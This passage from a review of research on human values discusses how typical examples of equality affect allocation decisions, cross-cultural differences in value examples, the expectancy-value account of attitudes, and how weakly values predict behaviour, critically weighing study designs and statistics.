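There are three ways a story about a job interview could affect how a reader divides points. It could change the value itself, for instance by making equality more important to the reader. It could serve as an analogy, so that the reader likens the other team to the rejected candidate without thinking about equality in general. Or it could leave the value unchanged but make the reader quicker to see that the value applies to the new situation.

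Maio and colleagues favour the last of these. They reason that unfair treatment of women is central to most people's idea of equality, so thinking about it keeps activation close to that idea. Thinking about left-handers could just as easily lead to thoughts of sport or dexterity. Someone who has just read about women should therefore be more likely than someone who has read about left-handers to see the quiz points as a question of equal treatment.

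The value itself showed little sign of changing. The type of case made no significant difference to how important equality was to people, how strongly they felt about it, or how far they wanted to use it in their decisions. In a separate test with 40 people, it didn't affect how quickly equality came to mind either, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. Nor did students who rated equality as more important share more equally than others in the same group. The only significant correlation was among the students in the first experiment who had thought about women, where those who rated equality as more important shared less equally (r = .36).

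The evidence against analogy is weaker. On a scale from 0 to 10, students in the fourth experiment rated the story's relevance to their allocation at an average of only 2.56 for the typical case and 2.07 for the atypical one. But people can draw an analogy without noticing it. The researchers had also excluded anyone who suspected a connection between the two tasks, and these were the people most likely to have noticed an analogy. The ratings are therefore evidence only against deliberate analogy.

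The fourth experiment was also meant to test the third route directly. After dividing the points, students rated how much they had considered success, protecting their own group, and equality. Maio and colleagues combined these ratings, with equality reversed, into a measure of how much each student had aimed to favour their own team. It averaged 4.71 after the story about the Black applicant and 6.17 after the one about the left-hander. Students who scored higher favoured their team much more when dividing the points (β = .74). Once the analysis took these aims into account, the story a student had read made almost no further difference (β = .02). Maio and colleagues conclude that the typical case changed what students were trying to do, which changed how they divided the points.

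However, the students reported their aims after making their choices, so their answers may only describe what they had done. Someone who has just given her own team 28 points and the other team 4 can hardly say that she was thinking mainly about equality. Maio and colleagues reply that the story still predicted the students' stated aims after they adjusted for the allocations (β = −.16, p < .05). But a small effect like this could appear even if the aims only described the choices, because the points are an imperfect measure of how generous a student was inclined to be, and adjusting for them would remove only part of the story's effect.

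The experiment does show the same difference in allocations with a new pair of cases. Unsurprisingly, students who shared more equally also said they had cared more about sharing equally, but the experiment doesn't show that they had this aim before they chose. Because it had no control group, it also can't show whether the typical story reduced selfish aims or the atypical one increased them, although the earlier experiments suggest that the typical story had the effect. A better test would be to ask some students, before they chose, what they thought the task was about, and check whether those who had read the typical story were more likely to mention fairness.

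### Typical, or just more serious?

Sex and race discrimination are more typical than a badly placed lectern, but people also hear about them more often, consider them more serious, and may worry more about seeming sexist or racist than about seeming to dislike left-handers. The scale that Maio and colleagues used to confirm that their cases differed in typicality included questions about how serious, important and newsworthy the discrimination was. Even so, the Black applicant's case averaged only 6.05 on this scale and the left-hander's 5.20. In the third experiment, they also checked whether readers felt sorrier for the Black applicant than for the one with the eye patch. The difference wasn't significant (7.60 against 6.90), but with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real one.

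One could separate the two explanations by comparing a typical but trivial case of inequality, such as a girl getting a smaller slice of cake than her brother, with a serious but unusual one. The different aspects of typicality also need to be separated. The Cardiff researchers planned to do this with helpfulness, where giving to charity is an example that comes easily to mind, giving £1,000 is closer to the ideal than giving £1, and £5 might be what people consider an average gift.

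Research on attitudes gives some independent support to the idea that typicality matters. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, describes an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Mackie in which students gave their opinions of two campus eating clubs and described their typical members. About three months later, the students had to choose someone to work with. Their opinion of a club predicted their willingness to work with a member better when the member had all the typical traits than when the member had only half of them. This shows that people apply a general attitude more readily to a typical case. Maio and colleagues make the more surprising claim that thinking about a typical case affects how people treat a later, unrelated one.

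That claim rests on small samples. In the first three experiments, the main test compared the typical case with the atypical and control groups combined. The published means and standard deviations imply that the typical group differed clearly from the atypical group alone in the first and third experiments (t of about 3), but only just significantly in the second (t of about 2). The fourth experiment's result was also only just significant (t(73) = 2.02). Across all four, the average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a few minutes' reading or writing. Even if the effect is that large, groups of 20 would detect it only about half the time, so four significant results in a row involved some luck, and the true effect may well be smaller.

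Frost's additional experiment makes it a little less likely that the researchers published only their successes. But one group of researchers ran all the experiments, and all the participants were students or sixth-formers in South Wales, most of them women. FORRT's online atlas of replication studies lists 58 studies from the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, which published the 2001 experiments, but does not list those experiments. Their absence means little because the atlas covers only a fraction of the journal. An independent laboratory would need about 150 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

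Hanel examined a different question in a larger study and found mostly negative results. He asked 749 people in Brazil, India and Britain about actions such as saving water and keeping secrets. He then tested whether their values were more closely related to their attitudes and intentions in countries where the action was a typical example of the value. Only three of 28 comparisons between countries showed a reliable difference, and all three were about putting up electric fences for family security. However, people asked whether they intend to save water have time to notice that it protects the environment, so typicality may affect their answers less than it affects what they do without much thought.

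Hanel suspects that the 2009 experiments found an effect because left-handers were such an unusual example, and that a slightly more typical one would have produced none. The third experiment counts against this, because discrimination against disabled people is a familiar problem, yet the difference between the typical and atypical cases was larger in that experiment than in any of the others.

### Do countries differ in their values or in their examples?

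People in different countries agree more than one might expect about how important various values are. In more than 50 countries, people tend to rate benevolence, universalism and self-direction as most important, and power and tradition as least important. Hanel and colleagues cite an analysis by Fischer and Schwartz in which a person's country explained, on average, only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how important people considered values. The rest was between people in the same country. Someone's nationality is therefore a poor guide to their values, though national averages can still be informative, since they correlate strongly with such things as economic development and corruption.

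People in different countries might still connect different examples with each value. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in north-eastern Brazil, south-western India and South Wales, most of them students, to describe situations in which a value mattered, including who was involved and what they did. Each person answered for four of the 23 values, so 23 to 44 people per country described each value.

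Some of the differences had obvious local explanations. Brazilians mentioned electric fences in connection with family security, and Indians mentioned caste in connection with equality. Putting rubbish in a bin was an example of protecting the environment for 62 per cent of the Brazilians but 3 per cent of the Indians. Creativity was associated with art by 57 per cent of the British participants but 6 per cent of the Indians. The gap between countries exceeded 50 percentage points only for these last two examples.

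Most of the variation in examples was between people in the same country. Only seven examples in Brazil and seven in Britain came from at least half of the people who answered for the value, and none did in India. Hanel and colleagues suggest that people seldom discuss their values and so never arrive at shared examples. The method may also exaggerate the variety. Many of the Indian participants wrote in a second language, and the researchers found some of their answers hard to interpret. People may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. British participants did not name women or Black people as groups to whom equality applies, as Brazilians did, although both groups are standard examples in Britain.

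People may easily recognise an example of a value even when it doesn't come to mind. In a second study, 677 people in Brazil and Britain saw examples of the same 23 values, such as "saving water", and chose which of six values each example promoted most. Hanel and colleagues counted an example as correctly matched if significantly more people chose the intended value than any other answer. Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples and the British 110 of 137, with 86 matched correctly in both countries. British participants had rarely thought of saving water as a way to protect the environment, but they easily recognised that it was.

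Participants in the two countries disagreed sharply on a few examples. In Brazil, 84 per cent thought that living your own life and not following the crowd showed self-discipline, while 83 per cent of the British participants chose freedom. In general, though, people in the two countries differed more in the examples they thought of than in the ones they accepted. The test was fairly easy because the five wrong values were picked at random and often had little to do with the example. Participants also didn't have to apply a value when doing so would leave somebody worse off.

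Hanel's analysis of the European Social Survey covered more than 56,000 people in 31 countries. People in Turkey rated equal treatment and equal opportunities almost exactly as important as people elsewhere did (2.06 against 2.10 on a six-point scale, where 1 is the most important). But they agreed much more that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce (2.20 against 3.61 on a five-point scale, where 1 is "agree strongly"). Turkish respondents who rated equality higher were slightly more likely to agree (r = .13), although a general habit of agreeing with statements could produce a correlation that weak. The survey had no question to distinguish two possible explanations. Some of these respondents may not have seen giving men priority for jobs as unequal, while others may have seen that it was unequal but thought a traditional idea of the family mattered more.

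## How do values shape attitudes?

Some of the Turkish respondents who prized equality but wanted men to have priority for scarce jobs may not have thought that such a priority threatened equality. If so, their attitude depended both on how much they cared about equality and on what they thought the policy would do to it. Rosenberg (1956), in *Cognitive structure and attitudinal affect*, built an account of attitudes on these two things, and the Australian psychologist Norman Feather later developed a similar one. Psychologists call it the expectancy-value account. In its simplest form, a person's attitude to something is

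A = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

where each w is the importance of a value to that person, and each b is how far they think the thing would promote the value (a positive number) or hinder it (a negative one).

Suppose the two members of the hiring panel have identical values. On Schwartz's scale, both rate equality 6, success 4 and social order 3. They also agree that the proposal to favour applicants from groups the employer has seldom hired would slightly frustrate ambitious applicants and cause some resentment. They disagree only about equality, which she thinks the proposal would promote and he thinks it would violate. If beliefs run from −3 to +3, their attitudes might look like this:

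| Value | Importance to both | Her belief | Her product | His belief | His product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 6 | +2 | +12 | −2 | −12 |
| Success | 4 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Social order | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Attitude | | | +5 | | −19 |

She is mildly in favour (+5) and he is strongly against (−19). If the importance of equality fell from 6 to 3 for both of them, her attitude would drop to −1 and his would rise to −13. The same change in a value's importance can therefore push two people's attitudes in opposite directions.

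The exact totals depend on where the importance scale puts its zero point, which is arbitrary. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 8 instead of −1 to 7, every importance score would go up by one. Her attitude would still be +5, but his would become −23. The account is safer as a claim about direction, that caring more about a value makes people more favourable towards whatever they think promotes it. It also doesn't require people to multiply numbers in their heads.

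People may also leave some values out of the sum. Kristiansen and Zanna (1994) describe their study of attitudes to affirmative action and capital punishment in *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes*. People were more favourable to a policy they thought would serve their values, but only if they considered those values relevant to the issue. In a similar example from Oyserman, people who value loyalty and authority trust the government more when thinking about defence spending, but not when thinking about health care.

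### Predicting political attitudes

If people disagree about what a policy does, the importance they give to a value may predict their attitude poorly, even when the value matters to all of them. Suppose one person thinks a policy promotes equality and another thinks it undermines equality, so that each extra point of importance they give to equality raises the first person's attitude by 2 and lowers the second's by 2. In a large group split evenly between these two views, importance and attitude would not correlate.

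Values predict broad political outlook better than that, but still modestly. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025) analyses a Dutch survey panel in which people who cared more about universalism placed themselves further to the left (r = −.22), as did those who cared more about self-direction (−.16) and benevolence (−.14). People who cared more about conformity placed themselves further to the right (.17). This order fits Schwartz's circle, but even universalism accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in where people placed themselves. *Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) found a similar correlation for specific policies. Among 182 people, support for civil rights policies correlated .25 with the importance they gave to equality, social justice and broad-mindedness.

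The two dimensions of the value circle also resemble the way political attitudes group together. Hanel and colleagues describe a study by Ashton and colleagues of 922 American adults' attitudes to 27 issues, such as school prayer and the minimum wage. Two dimensions described these attitudes better than a single left–right scale did. One ran from compassion to competition and correlated with self-transcendence versus self-enhancement. The other ran from moral regulation to individual freedom and correlated with conservation versus openness. A left–right scale combines these two kinds of disagreement, which helps to explain why left–right placement correlates only weakly with values.

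Attitudes depend substantially on beliefs about causes and effects, as well as on values. *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction reveal pathways for transformative sustainability* (2026) examines support for policies to protect species. People who cared more about nature were more supportive of every kind of policy except technological ones, which appealed more to people with self-interested values. People also supported conservation policies more if they thought that human activity was directly causing extinctions (β = 0.44). Their willingness to change their own behaviour depended mainly on whether they thought the change would work.

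People need to know something about politics to form such expectations. *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025) compares two models of how this knowledge affects people's use of their values. In the general use model, people apply their values to politics however much they know, while in the expertise interaction model, well-informed people do so more. The expectancy-value account allows for either, depending on the policy. Almost anyone can see how a ban on school prayer relates to tradition, but linking a change in tax thresholds to equality requires knowing who would pay more.

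The link between values and attitudes also varies between countries. Hanel and colleagues report that it tends to be weaker where people follow social norms more closely, and that universalism predicts attitudes to immigrants better in Western Europe than in the post-communist east. They suggest that people in more individualistic countries are freer to act on their own values. Measurement may also explain some of the difference, because a questionnaire that measures values less accurately in one country will produce weaker correlations there, even if people apply their values just as much.

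### From values to attitudes to behaviour

In *A Structural Equation Test of the Value-Attitude-Behavior Hierarchy*, Homer and Kahle (1988) proposed that values influence attitudes, which in turn influence behaviour. They tested this on shopping for natural foods using structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once and checks whether they could have produced the observed correlations. The data were consistent with values influencing behaviour through attitudes.

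If attitudes carry all the influence of values, the correlation between a value and a behaviour should equal the other two correlations multiplied together. For example, if valuing health correlates .30 with liking natural food, and liking it correlates .50 with buying it, then valuing health should correlate .15 with buying it. But the reverse chain predicts exactly the same figure. Someone might start buying natural food because a new shop opens nearby, come to like it, and then decide that health matters to them. A good fit therefore supports the idea that attitudes come between values and behaviour, but it doesn't show which came first. (Many studies of this chain also rely on people's own reports of what they do, and observed behaviour is a harder test.)

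The link between values, attitudes and behaviour seems to depend on what an attitude does for the person who holds it. Some attitudes express values, while others are utilitarian and reflect practical costs and benefits. Maio and Olson (1994), in *Value Attitude-Behavior Relations*, told people about a fictitious dance that would raise money for an enclosed smoking area on campus. Someone who objects to the dance because smoking harms others is drawing on a value, but someone who objects because they dislike the band probably isn't. The importance of people's values was related to their attitudes or behaviour when their attitudes to the dance expressed those values, but not when their attitudes were utilitarian.

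These two groups may have differed in other ways too, such as how much they cared about smoking. Maio and Olson therefore manipulated the function of an attitude in *Relations between values, attitudes, and behavioral intentions* (1995). They drew some people's attention to value-related reasons for their attitudes to donating to cancer research, and other people's to utilitarian reasons. Values were related to attitudes only in the first group, where the pattern of correlations followed Schwartz's circle. The experiment shows that attention to values can strengthen the link between values and attitudes, although people who have just considered value-related reasons may also want their next answers to be consistent with those reasons.

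The 1995 experiment also complicates Homer and Kahle's chain. In the value-expressive group, values still predicted whether people intended to donate after the analysis accounted for their attitudes, what they thought others expected, and how much control they felt they had. If values worked only through attitudes, they should not have improved the prediction. Either values also affect intentions directly or the attitude questions missed part of what people felt about donating.

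Whether an attitude has a moral basis affects which arguments can change it. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies in which moral counterarguments persuaded people more than non-moral ones did if their views rested on moral concerns. Non-moral counterarguments worked better on people whose views had less of a moral basis.

How much people rely on their values may also depend on distance. Ledgerwood and Trope (2010), in *Attitudes as Global and Local Action Guides*, distinguish evaluations that respond to the details of a situation from those that draw on what is constant across situations, including values. They propose that people rely more on the second kind when judging things far away in time or space. A panel member may therefore judge a hiring rule that begins in three years mostly by whether it is fair. If the rule applies to tomorrow's shortlist, he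 may be more affected by the colleague beside him or by an applicant he already likes.

### Attacking the value behind a policy

Researchers can get better evidence that values cause attitudes by changing a value and seeing whether attitudes change too. In the best-known attempt, a series of 2012 experiments by Kevin Blankenship, Duane Wegener and Renee Murray, attacking equality reduced support for affirmative action more than attacking affirmative action itself did. HuffPost's *Creating Attitude Change by Influencing Values* describes another experiment from the series, about laws requiring fair pay, which most students support. All the students read the same essay, which argued that such laws reduce productivity and can bankrupt companies. Some learned that its author, a professor, wanted to attack fair pay laws, and others that he wanted to attack equality. Support for the laws barely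 changed in the first group but fell substantially in the second.

Both groups read the same arguments, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the difference between them. The result fits the idea that people have had little practice in defending their values. However, the essay was about fair pay in both conditions. Students who thought its target was equality may have read it less critically and accepted its arguments about productivity. In that case, the label changed their attitudes by making the essay more persuasive, without changing how much they valued equality.

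Other results from the series are harder to explain by a critical mood alone. Attacks on equality reduced students' support for affirmative action and civil rights policies, but not for policies related to other values, such as letting the CIA read private emails (freedom) or nuclear power (the environment). The attacks also made students less confident about equality, and this loss of confidence predicted less support for the related policies. The researchers assigned the attacks but not the loss of confidence, so the evidence that lower confidence reduced support is partly correlational.

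Bringing a value to mind before an attitude is challenged may help protect that attitude, even if the value becomes no more important to the person. Blankenship and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which students rated equality either once or six times in a long survey and then read a proposal to abolish affirmative action on their campus. Rating it six times made equality more accessible but not more important to them. Reading the proposal significantly reduced support for affirmative action only among students who had rated equality once. The difference between the groups was just significant in each of two experiments, with 117 and 141 students (p = .04 both times), so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

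It may be easier to change people's minds about which values a policy serves. In Oregon State University's *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016), researchers led by Christopher Wolsko presented environmental protection as a matter of patriotism, obeying authority and defending the purity of nature. Conservatives were then more likely to support it. In the formula, this changes the beliefs (b) but not the importance of the values (w). But the patriotic language may also have made the message seem to come from a fellow conservative, which could persuade people whatever they thought about the environment.

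The value cited in an argument doesn't seem to have to be especially important to the listener. In an experiment by Maio and colleagues, people found a policy statement in favour of social justice more persuasive when it cited a value similar to social justice than when it cited an opposing one (5.99 against 5.13). How important they considered either value made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the expectancy-value account, in which an appeal to a value should work best on those who care most about it. With only about 80 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

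### When values conflict

The formula gives an attitude of zero both when a person thinks a policy affects none of their values and when they think it greatly benefits one value but does equal harm to another. The decision is difficult only in the second case.

According to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's value pluralism model, if one value matters much more to people in that position than the other, they can play down the weaker one and keep their reasoning simple. If both are very important to them and about equally so, they have to think harder. Tetlock measured this with integrative complexity, a score for how far someone acknowledges different sides of an issue and then connects them. A panel member who says only that the hiring proposal is fair would score low. She would score higher if she admitted that it might also be unfair to some applicants, and higher still if she worked out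 when the gain in fairness would justify that unfairness.

Tetlock (1984) scored the complexity of policy statements that 89 members of the British House of Commons made in interviews. Moderate socialists scored highest, followed by moderate conservatives and then politicians at either extreme. According to the model, this is because moderate socialists care strongly about both freedom and equality, which often conflict, whereas the others give one of them clear priority. Because the interviews were confidential, the politicians had less reason to simplify their views for voters.

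Later research doesn't support a general difference between left and right. According to an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, the earlier studies had only 307 participants between them, mostly from political elites, and rarely compared topics. The article reports newer research on more than 2,000 people and many topics, in which liberals and conservatives reasoned with about equal complexity. This counts against a fixed link between ideology and complexity, but not necessarily against Tetlock's model. If complexity comes from conflict between values, each side should reason in more complex ways about issues where its own values conflict.

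A more direct test did not support Tetlock's model. Kristiansen and Zanna describe a study by Kristiansen and Matheson in which students spent five minutes writing down their thoughts about allowing nuclear weapons in Canada, an issue that sets peace against national security. Students who ranked the two values as similarly important did not reason in more complex ways than other students. Perhaps the issue created too little conflict, since none of the students rated both values very highly. Kristiansen and Zanna also point out that supporters of nuclear weapons often believe that strength keeps the peace, so they see national security as a means to peace and have nothing to trade off. But some students did give complex answers, so people can apparently reason in complex ways without the conflict that the model requires.

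Kellstedt, Ramirez and colleagues (2019) distinguish three possible outcomes when several values bear on a policy. People may feel torn, reconcile the values, or give up some of one value for another. They propose that the outcome depends on how politically sophisticated a person is.

Conflict between values could explain why people endorse a principle but reject policies that follow from it. Staerklé (2009), in *Policy Attitudes, Ideological Values and Social Representations*, notes that people support equality in the abstract but favour tax breaks for the wealthy, and support human rights but accept the torture of a suspected terrorist. Someone who believes in both equality and reward for hard work could sincerely support a tax cut that increases inequality, although some political scientists have attributed such inconsistencies to ignorance. Staerklé adds that people associate values with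 groups. Most people favour solidarity, for instance, but their support drops sharply when the beneficiaries are the unemployed, whom many regard as violating the value of hard work.

People refuse even to consider some trades. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people asked to put a price on their children, their loyalty to their country or an act of friendship find the question morally offensive, not just hard to answer. This doesn't fit a model in which people simply add up weighted values. If loyalty has a finite weight and more money is always worth something, a large enough payment should outweigh loyalty. A rule in which people consider loyalty first, and money only when loyalty is not at stake, would fit better.

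However, refusing to name a price doesn't prove that someone follows such a rule. A parent who would be appalled to be asked what their child's safety is worth may still buy the cheaper of two cars, knowing it is slightly less safe. The parent has traded safety for money, but nobody described the choice that way, so the offence may come from having to make the comparison openly.

### Choosing values to justify an attitude

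Attitudes may also come first, with people looking for values to defend an attitude they already hold. Kristiansen and Zanna investigated this possibility in a 1988 study. Students gave their opinions on abortion on demand and on nuclear weapons in Canada, then ranked 18 values by importance in their own lives and by relevance to each issue.

Kristiansen and Zanna found that students on opposite sides of an issue agreed in many ways about which values were relevant to it. For instance, supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both ranked a world at peace as the most relevant value. But supporters thought national security was more relevant than opponents did, and supporters of abortion on demand thought freedom was more relevant than its opponents did. These differences remained after Kristiansen and Zanna adjusted for how important the values were to each student. They conclude that people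 appeal especially to whichever values support their side.

But the students might have formed their attitudes because they thought those values were relevant. A woman who sees abortion mainly as a question of freedom may support it for that reason, and she would give the same answers as someone who supported it first and thought of freedom afterwards. Only low self-monitors, who adjust their behaviour less to the people around them, showed the effect. Their attitudes tend to follow their values more closely than other people's do, so Kristiansen and Zanna accept that these students may have based their attitudes on their values rather than using the values to justify attitudes they already held.

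A study of pay by Dickinson, which they also describe, gives slightly stronger evidence. Students recommended wage changes for seven jobs and then justified them in writing. Their recommendations were related to their own values, but the values they cited were largely independent of these and came from familiar public arguments about pay. This suggests that the reasons people give are a poor guide to the values that influenced their judgements. The same applies to politicians. The texts in *ValuesML* (2026), a collection for detecting values in news and political manifestos, can show which values a party appeals to, but not whether those values led it to its policies.

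People may not know how their values shape their attitudes. In an experiment by Blankenship and colleagues, 190 students read an editorial against civil rights policies and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then gave them a made-up score, presented as an analysis of how far these thoughts came from their important values. Some students scored 9 out of 10 and others 2. Attitudes to the policies did not differ significantly between the groups, but students with the high score felt clearer about what their attitude was (6.36 against 5.57 on a nine-point scale). If a made-up score can affect how clear people feel about their attitudes, their accounts of where those attitudes came from need independent support.

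People may also justify dislike of a group by exaggerating how far its values differ from their own. Kristiansen studied lesbians who were active mainly in the women's movement and who tended to have less favourable attitudes to gay men than other lesbians did. Their values were very similar to those of gay men, but they saw no similarity. The differences they perceived accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in their attitudes to gay men. Dislike may have led them to imagine these differences, or the reverse.

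An experiment can separate these possibilities. Hanel and colleagues showed British participants how much people in Britain and Poland value security. Some saw the full spread of answers from both countries, which overlapped heavily, and others saw only the two averages on a scale that magnified the gap. Those who saw the overlap reported more positive attitudes to Polish people. Perceived differences in values can therefore affect attitudes to a group, although prejudice may still help to create those perceptions.

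The same logic applies to values and policies. A single survey can't separate the two directions, but these designs can help:

| Design | Result if values shape attitudes | Result if people choose values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change a value in a random half of participants | Attitudes to related policies change | Attitudes stay the same |
| Change an attitude in a random half | Values and their perceived relevance stay the same | The values that support the new attitude seem more important or relevant |
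| Survey the same people repeatedly | Earlier values predict later changes in attitudes | Earlier attitudes predict later changes in values |

The attacks on equality follow the first design, and *The Great American Values Test*, a 1979 television programme based on Rokeach's self-confrontation procedure, follows it less strictly. Kristiansen and Zanna report that people who watched the programme without interruption came to value freedom and equality more than non-viewers in another city, and had more favourable attitudes to Black people and the environment. But viewers chose whether to keep watching. The programme also discussed racism and ecology directly, so it could have changed those attitudes without changing any values first.

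Repeated surveys avoid artificial messages, but something else, such as a new job or new friends, could change a person's attitudes first and their values later. Values and attitudes may also influence each other in the same person, so evidence for one direction is not evidence against the other.

The second design would test justification most directly. Job applicants would first rate their values. An employer considering the hiring proposal could then tell a random half of them that it would improve their chances of being hired, and the other half that it would reduce them. If the first group then said that the proposal promoted equality, and the second said that it violated equality, their values could not explain the difference, because the applicants had been assigned to the groups at random.

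## How closely does behaviour follow values?

Values could predict people's attitudes better than their behaviour. For example, a woman on a hiring panel may support a policy because it promotes equality, but still spend most of the interview day chatting to the candidates she finds easiest to talk to. Supporting the policy takes almost no effort, whereas treating every candidate equally takes effort all day.

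Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior: Strength and Structure of Relations*, compared people's values with their everyday behaviour. They chose acts that seemed to express each of Schwartz's ten values, such as observing traditional customs on holidays (tradition), doing unconventional things (stimulation) and lending things to neighbours (benevolence). Participants rated how important the values were to them and how often they had done each act over a year. Partners or peers also reported on some participants' behaviour.

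Tradition and stimulation values correlated strongly with the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction correlated moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, a study of young people's substance use, reports that the strongest of these correlations were above .62. Coelho notes that conformity values didn't correlate with the behaviours meant to express them, but did correlate with traditional behaviours. Benevolence's place in the weakest group is surprising, since people in most countries rate it among the most important values.

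Later studies did the same with the 19 narrower values. *Values and behavior: Validating the refined value theory in Russia* (Schwartz and Butenko, 2014) found that 18 of the 19 correlated more with the acts chosen to express them than with any other acts. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, this was true of only 11. People's behaviour therefore seems to reflect the differences between values, but how much depends on the size of the correlations and on how researchers measure behaviour.

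### How much is a correlation of .30?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If valuing equality correlates .30 with treating people equally, differences in the value account for 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who values equality more than average has about a 60 per cent chance of treating people more equally than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of .62, the share of variation is 38 per cent and the chance is about 71 per cent.

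Correlations based on self-reports are probably too high. Ronald Fischer, in a chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, points out that people like to appear consistent and that using one questionnaire for both values and behaviour can inflate the link between them. Similar wording may inflate it further. Someone who says that respect for tradition is very important to them and that they often observe traditional customs has almost answered the same question twice. Lending a neighbour a drill is much less closely tied to the word "benevolence", and people can only do it if a neighbour needs one. Tradition could therefore correlate more strongly with behaviour than benevolence does, even if people acted on both values equally.

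Partners and friends can report on the behaviour instead, but they often share the person's values and think well of them. They also miss some behaviour, such as studying late at night before exams, which was one of the acts on the list. Fischer reports that observers' ratings of behaviour correlated less with values than people's own ratings did. If self-reports exaggerate the link and observers overlook some of the behaviour, the true correlation may lie between the two.

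Measuring a single act has the opposite effect, because any one act depends heavily on circumstances. A generous person may walk past a beggar because she is late for a train. Suppose benevolence correlates .15 with each of 20 kinds of helping, and these correlate .10 with one another. The correlation between benevolence and the total of all 20 is then

20 × .15 / √(20 + 20 × 19 × .10) = .39

because the accidents that affect one act tend to cancel out over many. A correlation of .15 with one act and .39 with a year's behaviour can thus describe the same person equally well.

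### What people do when someone is counting

Fischer and Diana Boer set out to combine the research on values, attitudes and behaviour in one meta-analysis. They found hardly any studies that had measured the same behaviour repeatedly, so their 2013 review covers only attitudes. Other meta-analyses have compared values with personality traits, which include tendencies to behave in certain ways. *Personality traits and personal values*, which combines 60 studies, found links that were consistent but generally not large. However, trait questionnaires are usually self-reports too.

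Many studies ask people what they intend to do, which is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Fischer cites a study of physical activity in which 46 per cent of 3,899 people didn't follow through on their intentions. In Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis of 47 experimental tests, intentions correlated only .18 with behaviour. If values influence behaviour mainly through intentions, much of that influence could be lost when people don't act on their intentions.

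The best-studied behaviour that researchers observe directly is how people share money in economic games. Fischer concludes that people who value universalism more tend to make choices that benefit others, and that this is the only reliable effect across a large number of studies. Roccas and Sagiv mention studies in which people who valued benevolence more gave more money in such a game, or were more likely to volunteer to help an experimenter. These results are reassuring because they don't depend on people's memories of their own behaviour. However, values may matter more in these games than at home or at work, because people have few habits to guide them when the rules are unfamiliar.

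Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, tried to study behaviour closer to ordinary life. They object that most researchers study only acts they already expect to express a value. In their second study, they asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, to describe in their own words what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and to rate how important nine values had been to them during that time. They collected reports of 9,416 acts, about 25 per person out of a possible 49.

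The method leaves little time for forgetting, and it captures mundane acts that a questionnaire about values would leave out. The study found meaningful links between values and what people were doing, but the ratings measure what Skimina and colleagues call value states, meaning how much a value matters to someone at a particular moment. A father who has just bathed his daughter will naturally rate caring for his family as important while he did it. His rating shows how he understands the act, but not whether people who generally value benevolence more spend more time bathing their children.

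### When do people act on a value?

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values have weak links with behaviour. Most people, including those who care little about benevolence, keep promises to friends because they would be in trouble if they didn't. Nobody has to go skydiving, so those who do are mostly people who want excitement. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* describes a study in which values were much more closely linked to empathy among men than among women. This fits the explanation, because women are expected to be empathetic whatever their values.

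Popular values can also be expected to correlate weakly with behaviour for a purely statistical reason. If nearly everyone rates benevolence highly, differences in ratings can explain little of the variation in behaviour. Suppose a value correlates .50 with behaviour in a group whose ratings vary widely. If the spread of ratings were half as large, and each extra point of importance still made the same difference to behaviour, the correlation would fall to about .28. Norms might narrow the spread by teaching everyone to approve of benevolence, but the narrower spread would lower the correlation even if nobody felt pressure to behave in a particular way.

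People who care most about a value seem to act on it most consistently. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) used a large and varied sample to estimate the correlation between a value and behaviour separately at different levels of the value's importance. The correlations were stronger at higher levels, even for behaviour that circumstances strongly constrain, such as how much people spend on clothes and shoes. This would make sense if a value has to reach a certain importance before it affects what someone does. For example, people who care little about tradition and people who care even less will both ignore most religious holidays, but someone who cares a great deal may keep twice as many as someone who cares moderately.

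An ordinary correlation averages over all these people, so it understates how closely the most committed follow a value and overstates it for everyone else. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found that highly important values still correlated more strongly than less important ones with behaviour one and two years later. Their samples ranged from 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults.

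Habit probably weakens the link between values and behaviour. A panel member who always starts with the application on top of the pile isn't consulting any value. Fischer argues that much daily behaviour is automatic or depends on the situation, and that values matter more for large, deliberate choices such as a career. Those choices then create habits. A woman might become a nurse because she values helping people, but after ten years she might help a patient because it is her shift. Her values would still partly explain her behaviour, but a study of one morning on the ward would find little evidence of them.

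Hardship may also leave people less free to act on their values. In a meta-analysis by Fischer and Boer, values correlated more strongly with personality traits in places with fewer ecological, financial and institutional threats.

### Believing that the act serves the value

As with attitudes, the same value can lead one person to do something and another to avoid it, depending on whether they think the act would serve or undermine the value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, call this judgement a value-instantiating belief and propose that a value can't motivate an act without one.

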